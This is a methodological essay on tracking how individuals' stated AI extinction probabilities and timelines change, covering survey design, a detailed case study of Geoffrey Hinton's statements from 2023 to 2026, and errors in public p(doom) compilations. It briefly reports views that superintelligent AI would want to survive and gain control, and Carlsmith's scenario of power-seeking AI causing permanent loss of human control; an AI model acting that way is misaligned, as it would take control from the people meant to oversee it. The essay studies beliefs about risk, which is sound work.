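# Reconstructing How Individuals' AI Risk Beliefs Change from Their Public Statements

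## Background: what a panel built from the public record would show

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) leads to human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer and Nobel laureate, at 10 to 20%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, at more than 95%. Such figures do not all estimate the same quantity, because the event, time span and conditions vary by speaker. Isaac King points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that one person may mean the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, and another the chance that everyone dies shortly after somebody builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

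A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach a named level of capability. People often give it as a median, the year by which they think there is a 50% chance that AI will have reached that level. Someone may expect very powerful AI soon and still have a low p(doom) because they expect it to go well. But many people have given both forecasts, and the public record of individuals' timelines is generally fuller than the record of their p(doom), so anyone who studies how beliefs about AI risk change ends up studying the two together.

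The term p(doom) probably first appeared in May 2009, in a comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, the web forum of the rationalist community (a loose group interested in reasoning well, many of whom took up AI risk early). For more than a decade it remained shorthand among rationalists and some AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and after Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founding figures, began warning publicly of the risks. Since then, people as different as Lina Khan, the former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and the live streamer Destiny have given their own estimates.

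*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that nobody has access to an objective probability of catastrophe, but that subjective expert estimates are still important inputs when governments and funders set priorities. The level of an estimate is hard to interpret, because informed people range from near zero to near certainty, and much of that spread probably comes from temperament, starting assumptions and what each person means by "doom". A change in one person's estimate is easier to learn from, at least in principle, because temperament mostly stays the same. If someone said 5% in 2021 and 30% in 2024, and meant the same thing both times, one can ask what changed their mind.

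Forecasts of extinction also cannot be scored if they come true. Track records are therefore mostly unavailable for deciding whom to believe, and how people revise their views is one of the few things left to look at. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the related point that asking the same experts the same questions repeatedly may help to separate genuine updating from noise and to identify which experts respond best to new evidence.

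### The same people, or the same kind of people

A panel is a dataset that follows the same people over several dates. A cross-section describes a group at one date, with no link between individuals at different dates. If the average belief differs between two cross-sections taken a few years apart, part of the difference may be within-person change, meaning that individuals changed their beliefs, and part may be composition change, meaning that the group now includes different people.

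Suppose five people put p(doom) at 5% and five put it at 30%, for an average of 17.5%. A few years later, three of the people at 5% have stopped talking about the subject, perhaps out of boredom. The average of the remaining seven is about 22.9%. Someone who saw only the two averages would conclude that the group had become more worried, though nobody changed their mind. The median would be even more misleading, since it rises from 17.5% to 30%.

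Anyone who has the names can correct the mistake. The seven people who speak on both dates averaged 22.9% each time, so their average change is zero. In general, the change in a group's average equals the average change among the people present both times plus a remainder from arrivals and departures. Here the remainder is the full 5.4 points. Separating the two parts requires linking individuals across dates.

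Changes in who gives estimates can also hide a real shift. Suppose all ten people raise their estimates by five points, to 10% and 35%, but this time three of the five more worried people stop giving estimates. The remaining seven average 120 divided by 7, or 17.1%, which is slightly below the group's original 17.5% even though everyone has become more worried.

### Why surveys of AI researchers leave the question open

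The best-known series of surveys in the field is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, which invited researchers who had published at leading AI venues the year before. The surveys had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. The combined forecast gave even odds of this by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

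The forecast moved thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047, in about fourteen months, which is a large change, but it is a change between groups. Grace and colleagues drew up a new list of recent authors for each round and compared one group's combined forecast with the next group's. Some people presumably answered more than once, as Grace acknowledges in *FAQ*, an October 2025 account of the survey's methods. Many researchers may have moved their own forecasts from 2060 to 2047 after ChatGPT arrived, but the reported change does not track individuals.

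Even a returning respondent would be hard to follow. To keep the survey short, the researchers give each person a random selection of the questions. They also randomise the form of the timing questions, so half the respondents are given probabilities and asked for years, and the other half are given years and asked for probabilities. In 2023, answers to the first form put even odds of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and answers to the second put them 34 years away. Someone who got one form in 2022 and the other in 2023 could seem to have changed their forecast by a decade or more when their beliefs had not changed.

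The answers are also anonymous. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) thank the participants who agreed to be named, including Yoshua Bengio and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. *The AI Risk Spectrum* records the figures they have given in public, 20% for Bengio and above 80% for Hendrycks, but no outside reader can tell which survey answers are theirs.

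The questions about catastrophe have the same limit. The median probability that respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This is equally consistent with nobody changing their mind and with many researchers growing alarmed while others relaxed or newcomers arrived who had never worried much. The means don't distinguish these cases either. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean answer to this question fell from 14% to 9%, but the mean answer to a question that asked more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment went from 15.7% to 16.2%. That second question had 149 respondents in 2022 and 1,321 in 2023.

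Grace and colleagues widened their invitation from two venues in 2022 to six in 2023. To check whether this affected the results, they looked separately at the 58% of 2023 respondents who had published at the original two, and found opinions very similar to those of the full sample. This is a good reason to doubt that the wider invitation produced the 2047 date. But the check doesn't address ordinary turnover, since a conference's authors are partly different people from one year to the next. Changes in who responds could affect the forecast, because groups of researchers differ in their expectations. Those who took their first degree in Asia expect high-level machine intelligence earlier than others do, and in 2023 they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond.

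None of this matters much to someone who wants to know what the field as a whole thinks. It becomes a problem when a reader treats successive surveys as one opinion changing over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does this when it describes a "trajectory" with "a consistent shift toward earlier estimates". The survey results it cites give even odds by roughly midcentury, then by 2061, then by 2047. They come from different sets of respondents, and the dates do not get consistently earlier, since the second is the latest.

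One survey is an exception. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote again in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 round. They received 84 replies and could match 49 of them to the same person's earlier answers. For those 49 people, the even-odds date for high-level machine intelligence moved back fourteen years, from 2062 to 2076. The date was 2058 for the whole 2016 group and 2060 for a fresh sample of conference authors in 2019. Comparing only those two groups suggests little change, and Zhang and colleagues describe that comparison as a sign of stability.

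The sample of 49 is too small to rely on, and the shift was not statistically significant. The fresh sample also saw a somewhat different definition of the target. And the 49 may be unrepresentative of the people who first took part: their 2016 forecast was four years later than the whole group's, and researchers with first degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied in 2019 against 29% of those who did not. But the same 49 people gave both forecasts, so a change in who was answering cannot explain the move from 2062 to 2076.

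The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* announced a much larger panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that surveys AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting contests) and members of the public. In the first round, in the summer of 2025, and again in the spring of 2026, panelists judged how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7 and the rise of humans is at level 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 in the first round to 8.06 in the later one.

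The institute could also track individual changes, because 264 experts and superforecasters had completed both rounds. About 74% of them stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than a point and 11% went down by more than a point. Two cross-sections would have shown the modest rise but missed the people whose forecasts fell. A similar result for p(doom) would be useful, but this question measures the size of AI's impact, which could be large and good, and the panel has no data from before the summer of 2025.

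### The appeal of old statements

For earlier years, then, one has to work with what people happened to say at the time, and a lot of it survives. Forum posts, interviews and podcasts are usually dated, and they are free to collect, though reading and listening to them takes hours. They also go back a long way. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered written questions about AI risk on LessWrong in 2011, five years before the first of Grace's surveys. By 2018, according to Zhang and colleagues, AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, although their quality varied. Several people have since compiled lists of p(doom) figures.

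Old statements do not depend on memory, either. A researcher who tries today to recall what they thought in 2019 has to reconstruct it, knowing everything that has happened since, whereas a comment they posted in 2019 preserves what they wrote then. Unlike the survey answers, public statements also come with names, so anyone with patience can put one person's estimates in date order and call the result a trajectory. Doing this for enough people produces something that resembles a panel, which one could hope to use to see who changed their mind, when, and by how much.

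Three problems make it hard to infer changes in belief from public statements. First, people choose whether and when to speak, so those who stop speaking, or speak only after changing their minds, can distort the record much as the three silent people did in the example. Second, people choose how to present themselves, and a chief executive or a campaigner may have reasons to give a number other than the one they privately believe. Third, the meaning and precision of a statement can vary between occasions, so 10% in one interview and 20% in the next may be answers to different questions.

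## What one public statement shows about a person's belief

Before a person's belief becomes an entry in a dataset, they have to decide to talk about it and choose a form that suits the audience, such as an exact percentage, a range, or a phrase like "a real possibility". A journalist or listener then quotes part of what they said, and someone compiling a list codes the quotation as a number with a name, a date and a description of the event.

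Mistakes can enter at any of these steps, and sometimes only the speaker can spot them. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten after "a minor spat over someone misinterpreting my AI beliefs". He collected his estimates there so that he could refer people to them. For example, he gives AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Few people collect their estimates like this, so a compiler usually has to work from remarks.

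For one person on one occasion, it helps to think of the number as a sum:

stated estimate = held belief + presentation + effect of the question's wording + noise

The held belief is what the person would say if someone asked them privately, carefully and without consequences. Presentation is how much they adjust the number for their audience. The wording effect is how much the question's wording changes the answer, and it can be large, as it was between the two forms of the survey question about high-level machine intelligence. Noise is everything else, such as mood, haste and rounding. Errors in quoting and coding add to these, but anyone can correct them by checking the recording.

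If the same person speaks twice, subtracting the first statement from the second gives:

change in stated estimate = change in held belief + change in presentation + change in wording effect + change in noise

Someone who says 10% one year and 20% the next may have become ten points more worried. Or they may have left a job that made them cautious in public, or met an interviewer who suggested a higher number. Or they may have gone from 14% to 16% and rounded to the nearest ten both times. The two numbers alone can't distinguish these cases, because they give only the total change, and any of the four explanations could account for some of it.

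A constant bias in someone's public statements cancels out when two of those statements are compared. If somebody always gives a probability ten points below what they believe, both statements are ten points too low and the difference between them is correct. The bias doesn't cancel if the person's presentation changes between the two dates. A constant bias is also only an approximation, since probabilities can't go below zero, and someone who believes 5% can't give a figure ten points lower.

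### A person's own view and their view after listening to others

"Held belief" is ambiguous. A person's independent impression is what they think before giving weight to other people's opinions, and their all-things-considered estimate is what they think after. A doctor might read a scan as probably cancer, learn that three good colleagues disagree, and conclude that cancer is unlikely, even though the scan still looks like cancer to them. Both are honest answers to "what do you think?", and speakers rarely say which one they are giving.

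A person's all-things-considered estimate can rise because their friends became more worried, even if their independent impression stays the same. If many people in a panel defer to one another, one person's change of mind can show up several times and look like several people responding to evidence. Independent impressions are better for finding out who was persuaded by what, but people mostly publish all-things-considered estimates.

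### What Geoffrey Hinton said, from 2023 to 2026

Hinton is a good test case because journalists have asked him about extinction for years, and because he once gave both kinds of estimate in the same answer.

CBS published an interview with Geoffrey Hinton on 25 March 2023, shortly before he left Google. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked him to put a number on the chances of AI wiping out humanity. Hinton laughed and said it was somewhere between naught and 100%, then added that it was "not inconceivable" and "That's all I'll say." Articles about the interview often left out this context, so a forum user transcribed the exchange in *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*. The user concluded that Hinton might or might not put the chance above 1%, or above 10%, and plausibly just didn't want to give a figure publicly. That seems right, so any series of Hinton's p(doom) estimates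 should leave March 2023 blank. The interview does provide a usable timeline, since Hinton said he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years and now thought it might take 20 years or less.

According to *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网), Hinton first spoke in 2023 of a roughly 10% chance that AI would have catastrophic consequences for humanity. "Catastrophic consequences" could include many outcomes other than extinction.

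In June 2024 METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, posted a video of a question session with Hinton. He said he actually thought the existential risk was "more than 50%", but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He said a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know" was 10 to 20%. He therefore gave both his independent impression and a lower, all-things-considered estimate in the same answer.

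It isn't clear which of these estimates to call his held belief. If he sincerely defers to his colleagues, he believes 10 to 20% and the presentation term is about zero. If the deference is mostly politeness, he believes more than 50% and the presentation term is minus 30 points or more. "I don't say that" suggests he was adjusting for his audience, while the remark about everybody's opinions suggests he was averaging them. He was probably doing some of each.

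Because he defers to others, his public number also changes little when his own view changes. Suppose, for illustration, that his own view is 50%, that the people he listens to average 5%, and that he gives his own view a weight of 22%. His combined estimate is 0.22 × 50 + 0.78 × 5, or 14.9%, near the middle of his 10 to 20% range. If his own view rose to 60%, the combined estimate would rise only to 17.1%. With these weights, the combined estimate would stay within his range if his own view were anywhere from about 28% to 73%. A steady public number is therefore weak evidence that his own view is steady.

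In December 2024, BBC Radio 4's Today programme asked Hinton whether he had changed his analysis of the risk that AI would wipe out humanity. "Not really," he said, and put the chance at 10 to 20%. The guest editor, former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that he was going up, and Hinton replied, "If anything". The Guardian then reported in a headline that he had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity. Nearly two years later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 still reported that he gave 10% in 2023 and raised it a year later.

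The evidence for an increase is thin. Hinton had already given 10 to 20% in June, so the figure was at least six months old when it became news. The older 10% falls within the newer range and seems to have described a broader event. He also denied that his estimate had changed before partly conceding that it had. A modest rise between 2023 and the middle of 2024 is possible, and "If anything" is slight evidence for it, but nothing suggests that he changed his mind in December 2024. Comparing the same reply with the "more than 50%" from June would just as easily show a decrease. At least one commentator has read it this way, describing a fall from 50% to about 15% and offering a reason for it.

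The event Hinton was estimating changed again in April 2025. *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he told CBS he happened to agree with Elon Musk on a 10 to 20% chance that AI systems "will take over". He called this a "wild guess". He claimed more firmly that the probability was very likely between 1% and 99%, and thought nearly all experts would accept that. A takeover need not kill everyone, so this estimate is for a different event from the one in the Guardian's headline, although the numbers match.

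That July he spoke on stage with the journalist Nicholas Thompson. Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), reports that he estimated a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years. This is a paraphrase, and the summariser could easily have shortened "10 to 20%" to its upper end. In August, according to Fortune (2025), he argued that superintelligent AI would want to survive and gain control, so developers should give it something like a "maternal instinct" towards people. A coder who turned this proposal into a probability would be inventing data, even though his proposing a remedy could be read as a sign of hope.

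New articles also repeat old figures. *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which describes an onstage conversation with Hinton, gives his belief as a 10 to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years. That period ends in 2054 if counted from December 2024 and in 2056 if counted from June 2026. A compiler who dated the estimate by the article would record a new statement, with a later deadline, that Hinton may never have made.

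Hinton's next real statement came on the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had just resigned with a public warning, and his colleague Evan Hubinger had backed him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported Hubinger's view that the chance of human extinction within the next decade is over 10%. The presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, put that claim to Hinton. He replied that 10% "seems not an unreasonable estimate to me", and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible one. He also said it would be silly to put the chance at only 1%.

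The wording of the question probably shaped much of Hinton's answer. Derbyshire supplied the number, the event and the ten-year horizon, and Hinton did not object. Had Hubinger said 5% or 20%, Hinton might well have found that reasonable too. Reporters then made the answer sound firmer than it was. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton’s AI warning* (2026) reported that he told the BBC the probability was over 10%, but he did not say this in the quotation a few paragraphs later. 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), drawing on a Business Insider story, credited the original claim to Coxon instead of Hubinger, so anyone coding from that article would also have recorded a number for the wrong person.

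In October Hinton answered Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who had complained that the 10 to 20% figure was "not grounded on science". *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hinton told the Guardian he was pointing to a serious risk rather than making a specific prediction, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. According to 凤凰网, he added that he gave a number to show that the risk is serious. This is unusually direct evidence about the presentation term. If he chooses the number to convey seriousness, he has little reason to revise it while the risk still seems serious to him, even if his private probability changes.

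In November, Kennedy (2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*) asked him whether AI could really exterminate mankind, and he said there was "a significant chance". That sounds stronger than "not inconceivable", but neither phrase converts into a percentage.

### The same series drawn three ways

The table sorts the statements that bear on a probability. The second column holds the number a reader would take from the coverage.

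| Date and occasion | Headline number | Independent impression | All-things-considered estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023, CBS | none | unknown | unknown |
| 2023, first figure | 10% | unknown | unknown |
| June 2024, METR | over 50%, or 10–20% | over 50% | 10–20% |
| December 2024, BBC Radio 4 | 10–20% | unknown | probably 10–20% |
| April 2025, CBS | 10–20% (takeover) | unknown | probably 10–20% |
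| July 2025, with Thompson | 20% (within 20 years) | unknown | probably 20% or a little less |
| September 2026, BBC Newsnight | 10%, or "over 10%" (within 10 years) | unknown | perhaps about 10% |
| October 2026, the Guardian | 10–20% | unknown | no clear new figure |
| November 2026, Channel 4 News | none | unknown | unknown |

A line through the headline numbers climbs from 10% in 2023, perhaps jumps above 50% in mid-2024, falls back to about 15%, reaches 20% in July 2025 and drops to 10% in September 2026. Someone could give a plausible explanation for each change.

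The record contains only one data point for Hinton's independent impression, meaning his own view of the danger, and it dates from June 2024. One point is not enough to tell whether that view changed before or after then.

Hinton's all-things-considered estimates are close to flat. They are identical from June 2024 to April 2025, and the 20% he gave in July 2025 is the top of the same range. His 2026 estimate dropped to 10%, but it covers only one decade. If the risk were the same every year, a 15% chance over 30 years would come to about 5% per decade, so the 2026 estimate, read literally, implies roughly twice as much risk per year. However, Hinton was reacting to somebody else's figure, and he presumably doesn't think the risk is spread evenly, so this is only a hint that his estimate of the yearly risk rose.

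The best-supported change in Hinton's beliefs is about timing. On Newsnight, as 凤凰网 reported, he said the window in which disaster might come had shrunk from 30 to 50 years, to 10 to 20, and now to perhaps ten or less. His memory may make the change look neater than it was, but two earlier statements support it. In March 2023 he thought general-purpose AI might take 20 years or less, which meant by 2043. In April 2025, Nolan reported, he thought AI with humanlike abilities could arrive in ten years or less, which meant by 2035. The latest date in his forecast moved eight years earlier in two years, so he was not simply counting down to a fixed date. These are loose forecasts of what might happen, not medians, but they concern roughly the same event and move in the same direction, and he describes the change himself.

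### Whether a quick number records a belief at all

The discussion so far assumes that a person's number reflects a belief steady enough to be worth measuring. Some of the people who give these numbers doubt this. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a collection of published figures, notes that many estimators described their numbers as varying from day to day, still in development, or very quick and dirty. It names Katja Grace, Joseph Carlsmith, Peter Wildeford, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano among them, and it advises treating the numbers as "glimpses of their thinking at that moment". An executive who answers the question at the end of a podcast has probably thought about it less than these people, who have considered it for years.

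An example from the same collection shows how a number could wander without any real change of view. Carlsmith, a philosopher, estimated in 2021 the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, by multiplying six probabilities:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically: 65%.
- There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.
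- Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
- Some deployed systems do seek power, with very harmful results: 65%.
- This grows until humanity permanently loses control: 40%.
- That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe: 95%.

The product is about 5%. If he had felt ten points gloomier about each of the first five steps, the answer would have been about 12%, and if he had felt ten points more cheerful, it would have been about 2%. Few people can tell a 40% feeling from a 50% feeling, so a sixfold range is within reach of an ordinary change of mood. (Independent errors on the separate steps would partly cancel. A mood that affects all of them does not.)

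A natural reply is that noise averages out. Suppose someone's answers vary around a stable belief with a standard deviation of five points. The difference between two single answers then has a standard deviation of about seven points, enough to hide a real change of five. With eight answers from each period, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 2.5 points, and a five-point change becomes detectable. On this view, noisy statements are usable if there are enough of them, and prominent people give many interviews.

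I think the reply is correct about noise, but it requires more statements than the record usually contains. In the Hinton series, he gave or accepted a figure on five occasions between June 2024 and September 2026, while the calculation above requires sixteen. Those five are hardly independent, since someone who has said "10 to 20%" on the radio is likely to say it again on television. Memory and habit can therefore make the series look smooth. Averaging also doesn't remove the effects of presentation or wording if these push every answer the same way. And pooling a year of interviews blurs the date of any change, which is one of the things a panel is supposed to reveal.

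If someone's estimate goes from 5% to 50% on the same question, a five-point variation in their answers hardly matters. For smaller changes, it may be better to ask people directly whether they have changed their minds, as the Today programme did with Hinton. His answer, "Not really", depended on his memory of his earlier view, but it didn't require him to give the same number twice.

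## Existing compilations and their errors

Several people have compiled public statements about AI risk, so someone building a panel can start from their lists. Most of these compilers wanted to show what prominent people think now, which takes only one figure per person. A panel also needs the earlier figures, but whoever updates such a list has little reason to keep them.

### One row per person

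The best-known list is the table in Wikipedia's article on p(doom). In December 2026 it had 39 rows, one per person, each with a figure and usually a date. Volunteers maintain it and normally replace the old figure when they find a newer one. A few traces of earlier views survive, such as a footnote to Dan Hendrycks's entry (more than 80%, December 2023) that gives his estimate two years before as about 20%. The streamer Destiny's entry has only the figure of 5%, from a February 2026 podcast episode titled "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End", and omits whatever he said at the start.

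The rows also come from different years. Holden Karnofsky's dates from August 2022, Yoshua Bengio's from July 2023 and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's from October 2026. Averaging the column mixes opinions from before ChatGPT with opinions from four years later, so the table is not even a good cross-section.

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, publishes a *List of p(doom) values*. Most rows are for a person or a surveyed group, and a few give the risk of dangers such as Russian roulette and shark attacks for comparison. Each percentage links to its source, but the rows have no dates. A copy from May 2026 still listed Lina Khan as head of the Federal Trade Commission. The note on Hinton reads "Recently said 'Kinda 50-50' on good outcomes for humanity", followed by "Earlier he mentioned 10%". Because the page is undated, readers can't tell from the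 note when he made either remark.

A chart on a Simon Fraser University website, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, accompanies a book by William Leiss and Richard Smith. It sorts people by their reasoning into four groups, from those who think outside controls on AI will suffice to those who think nobody can solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend). It also marks people who lead or co-founded companies that build AI systems. Both labels would be useful in a panel, because someone can change groups without changing their percentage. But the caption credits its sources only collectively, as interviews, surveys, posts and public statements, so the chart is a poor source of dates.

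Compilers also borrow from one another. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a 2026 chart, sends readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for references. Wikipedia cites two sources for Roman Yampolskiy's figure, and one is a post in which he gave his number alongside a link to PauseAI's list. Agreement between two lists is therefore weak evidence that either compiler checked the figure.

### One row per estimate

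The AI Impacts table that contains Carlsmith's multiplication is more useful for a panel because each row is an estimate. It has 25 estimates from 15 people and describes what each person was estimating. It keeps older estimates and has a column headed "Most Recent?" to distinguish them from current ones.

A "No" in this column can mean either that the person has since given a newer figure or that the figure was conditional and never their best guess. In five of the ten "No" rows, the person has a later "Yes" row. Carlsmith, for example, replaced his 2021 estimate of 5% with "greater than 10%" in 2022. The other five are conditional estimates, such as the two that the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave gave for a world with no safety work and a world with the best possible safety work. A reader who took every "No" as an abandoned opinion would wrongly conclude that Gleave changed his mind twice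 in one conversation.

Five people in the table have estimates from more than one year, and only Carlsmith's have the same description each time. Katja Grace's 7% from 2022 is for AI destroying the world, and her 19% from 2023 is for a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control cognitive labour. The table dates estimates only by year and was last edited in December 2023.

Some of the "Yes" entries were already out of date by then. Paul Christiano's is 10%, from 2019, although he had published new figures (for differently defined events) in April 2023. The entry for Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, is 5%, from 2020. Much of the AI Impacts table comes from an older database by Michael Aird, who noted that Shah seems to have raised his estimate to about 9% later that year because he had become more pessimistic about scenarios in which AI advances in sudden jumps. The AI Impacts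 table does not include that revision.

In *Database of existential risk estimates*, Aird (2020) announced a spreadsheet that other people could help extend. Each row gives one estimate, who made it, when, what it was about, and a link. In one column, Aird answers the question "Have I properly read the source myself?" In a copy from May 2020, he answered yes for eight of the nine rows on AI, but no for seven of the twelve rows on total existential risk, most of which he took from an earlier academic review. No other list of p(doom) figures has such a column.

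Aird's notes contain much of the information that a panel needs and that later compilers left out. He recorded that Shah's 5% was an independent impression, meaning Shah's opinion before adjusting for other people's views. Christiano had said of his 10%, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers". Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave his figures aloud in a 2014 interview. Aird noted that they answered at least two different questions, one about AI in general and one about AI that is actually superintelligent, but AI Impacts lists them as a single range, 33 to 50%. Aird last updated the database in May 2023.

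### One row per quotation

The third kind of list covers timelines more than p(doom). Jessica Taylor, who posts on LessWrong as jessicata, has compiled AI predictions for each year since 2023. She explains in *2023 in AI predictions* that whenever she sees a prediction, she sets an email reminder for the date it falls due, and that she publishes most of these reminders at the end of the year. Each row is a quotation, filed under the year in which it can be checked. Taylor also marks expired predictions true or false.

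Her lists preserve people's words, and she keeps old statements by starting a new list each year. But she files quotations by target date, so finding one person's statements means searching several posts for their name. Searching for Elon Musk turns up three statements. In November 2023 he thought AI that could write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology was less than three years away. He treated AI "smarter than the smartest human at anything" as a higher bar and gave no date for it. In 2024 he thought AI would probably be smarter than any single human the next year. In 2025 he thought AI smarter than any human at anything might come that year, and if not, "next year for sure". Only the last two are close enough to compare, and between them his date moved from probably 2025 to 2026 at the latest.

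Filing by year also requires interpretation. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked when the last person who would ever be employable at intellectual labour was born, and suggested 2016 or 2020. Taylor filed this under December 2034 by adding 18 years to the first date or 14 to the second, and explained this in a note. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, appears under 2028 for observing that "everyone" had gone from expecting 30 to 50 years to expecting three to five. The quotation doesn't show whether he agrees, and Taylor warns that some entries are like this. In the 2025 list, she misread a forecast by the research group Forethought and filed it under 2035, then replaced it after a commenter pointed out the mistake.

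Several readers of the 2023 list objected that it favoured short timelines. Taylor replied that long timelines hadn't stood out to her because they had seemed like the default. She added some to the list. She calls the 2025 list a "convenience sample".

| Compilation | Kept by | One row is | Do old values survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia table | volunteer editors | a person | mostly in the page history |
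| List of p(doom) values | PauseAI, a campaign group | a person or surveyed group | a few notes; otherwise in old copies |
| Simon Fraser University chart | a site accompanying a book by Leiss and Smith | a person | no |
| Table of AI risk estimates | AI Impacts | an estimate | yes, to 2023 |
| Database of existential risk estimates | Aird | an estimate | yes, some only in notes, to 2023 |
| Yearly lists of predictions | jessicata | a quotation | yes, one list per year |

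### Checking the Wikipedia table against its sources

In at least three rows of Wikipedia's table, the one most readers meet, the date column gives the day an editor looked at the source, not the day of the statement. For Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, the two dates are two days apart. The investor Marc Andreessen's 0% is dated 19 June 2024 but comes from a New Yorker article of 11 March 2024. Shane Legg's 5 to 50% is dated 23 May 2025 but comes from answers he gave on LessWrong in 2011, in Alexander Kruel's *Interview series on risks from AI*.

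The interview also shows that the figure has little to do with p(doom) as most people use the term. Kruel asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI. Legg replied that it depended on definitions, and considered the case where extinction comes within a year of something like human-level AI. "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe ..." he wrote, adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The entry is therefore an uncertain guess from 2011 about extinction within a one-year window, assuming the AI was built badly. The wrong date could also seriously distort panel data. A compiler who had found the interview independently would enter 5 to 50% for 2011, take 5 to 50% for 2025 from Wikipedia, and conclude that Legg's view had held steady for fourteen years, when both entries came from the same sentence.

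Other entries carry the date of news coverage rather than of the estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord's 10% is dated to an Australian ABC News article from October 2023, but Aird lists the same 10% from Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Unless Ord repeated the figure to ABC, the entry is three years late. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is listed at 10 to 25% with a date in September 2025. The headline of the Axios article from that day quotes him as giving a 25% chance that things go really badly. Older copies of the table, which had no date column, already listed him at 10 to 25%, so an editor seems to have put a new date on an old range.

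Nine rows, including those of Yudkowsky, Musk and Khan, have no date, though the references sometimes supply one. Yampolskiy's undated "99.9%–99.999999%" combines two statements, although it looks like a range. He posted the higher figure in March 2024, and Business Insider reported the lower one that June. If both were exact, his estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding doom rose from one in a hundred million to one in a thousand within three months, a factor of 100,000. He much more likely chose both numbers for emphasis.

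In some rows the figure isn't the person's own estimate. Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, is listed at 10 to 90%. In the source, a 2022 post about how to align transformative AI if it arrives very soon, he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone highly confident about whether AI would take over, meaning anyone who put the odds below 10% or above 90%. The range shows how confident he thought other people should be, and his own estimate presumably falls somewhere within it. PauseAI orders people from the highest figure to the lowest and puts Karnofsky next to Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, who gave 50%, so somebody probably took the midpoint of Karnofsky's range.

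Wikipedia's table lists Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, at ">0%". In the October 2025 interview it cites, he called the risk "Big enough to take seriously". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is also listed at ">0%", for saying the risk was worth researching really carefully. Almost everyone in the table could truthfully claim more than zero, so these entries add no information, and a reader may well take them to mean "close to zero", which neither man suggested. If Altman gave 10% in a future interview, a panel that had coded his first remark as 0% would show a large change even if his view had stayed the same. Both rows should give the man's words and leave the number blank.

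The entry for Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, is below 0.01%, with the explanation that doom from AI is "Less likely than an asteroid wiping us out". Ord's estimate for an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet over the next century, in Aird's database, is 0.0001%, a hundredth of the figure in the table. LeCun's remark compares two risks, so the number depends on whose asteroid estimate the compiler uses.

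### Recovering the values that editors overwrote

Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, with the time of each edit, in its public page history. A researcher can compare copies of the table from, say, the end of each quarter and list every change in a person's figure. The reference that the editor added with each change leads to the person's statement. The time of the edit gives only the latest possible date for the statement, which may be much older, as in Legg's case.

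Some of these changes will be corrections. If an editor replaced Karnofsky's 10 to 90% with a number he had actually given, the page history would look as if he had changed his mind. To tell a correction from a change of mind, a reader has to check the sources cited before and after the edit.

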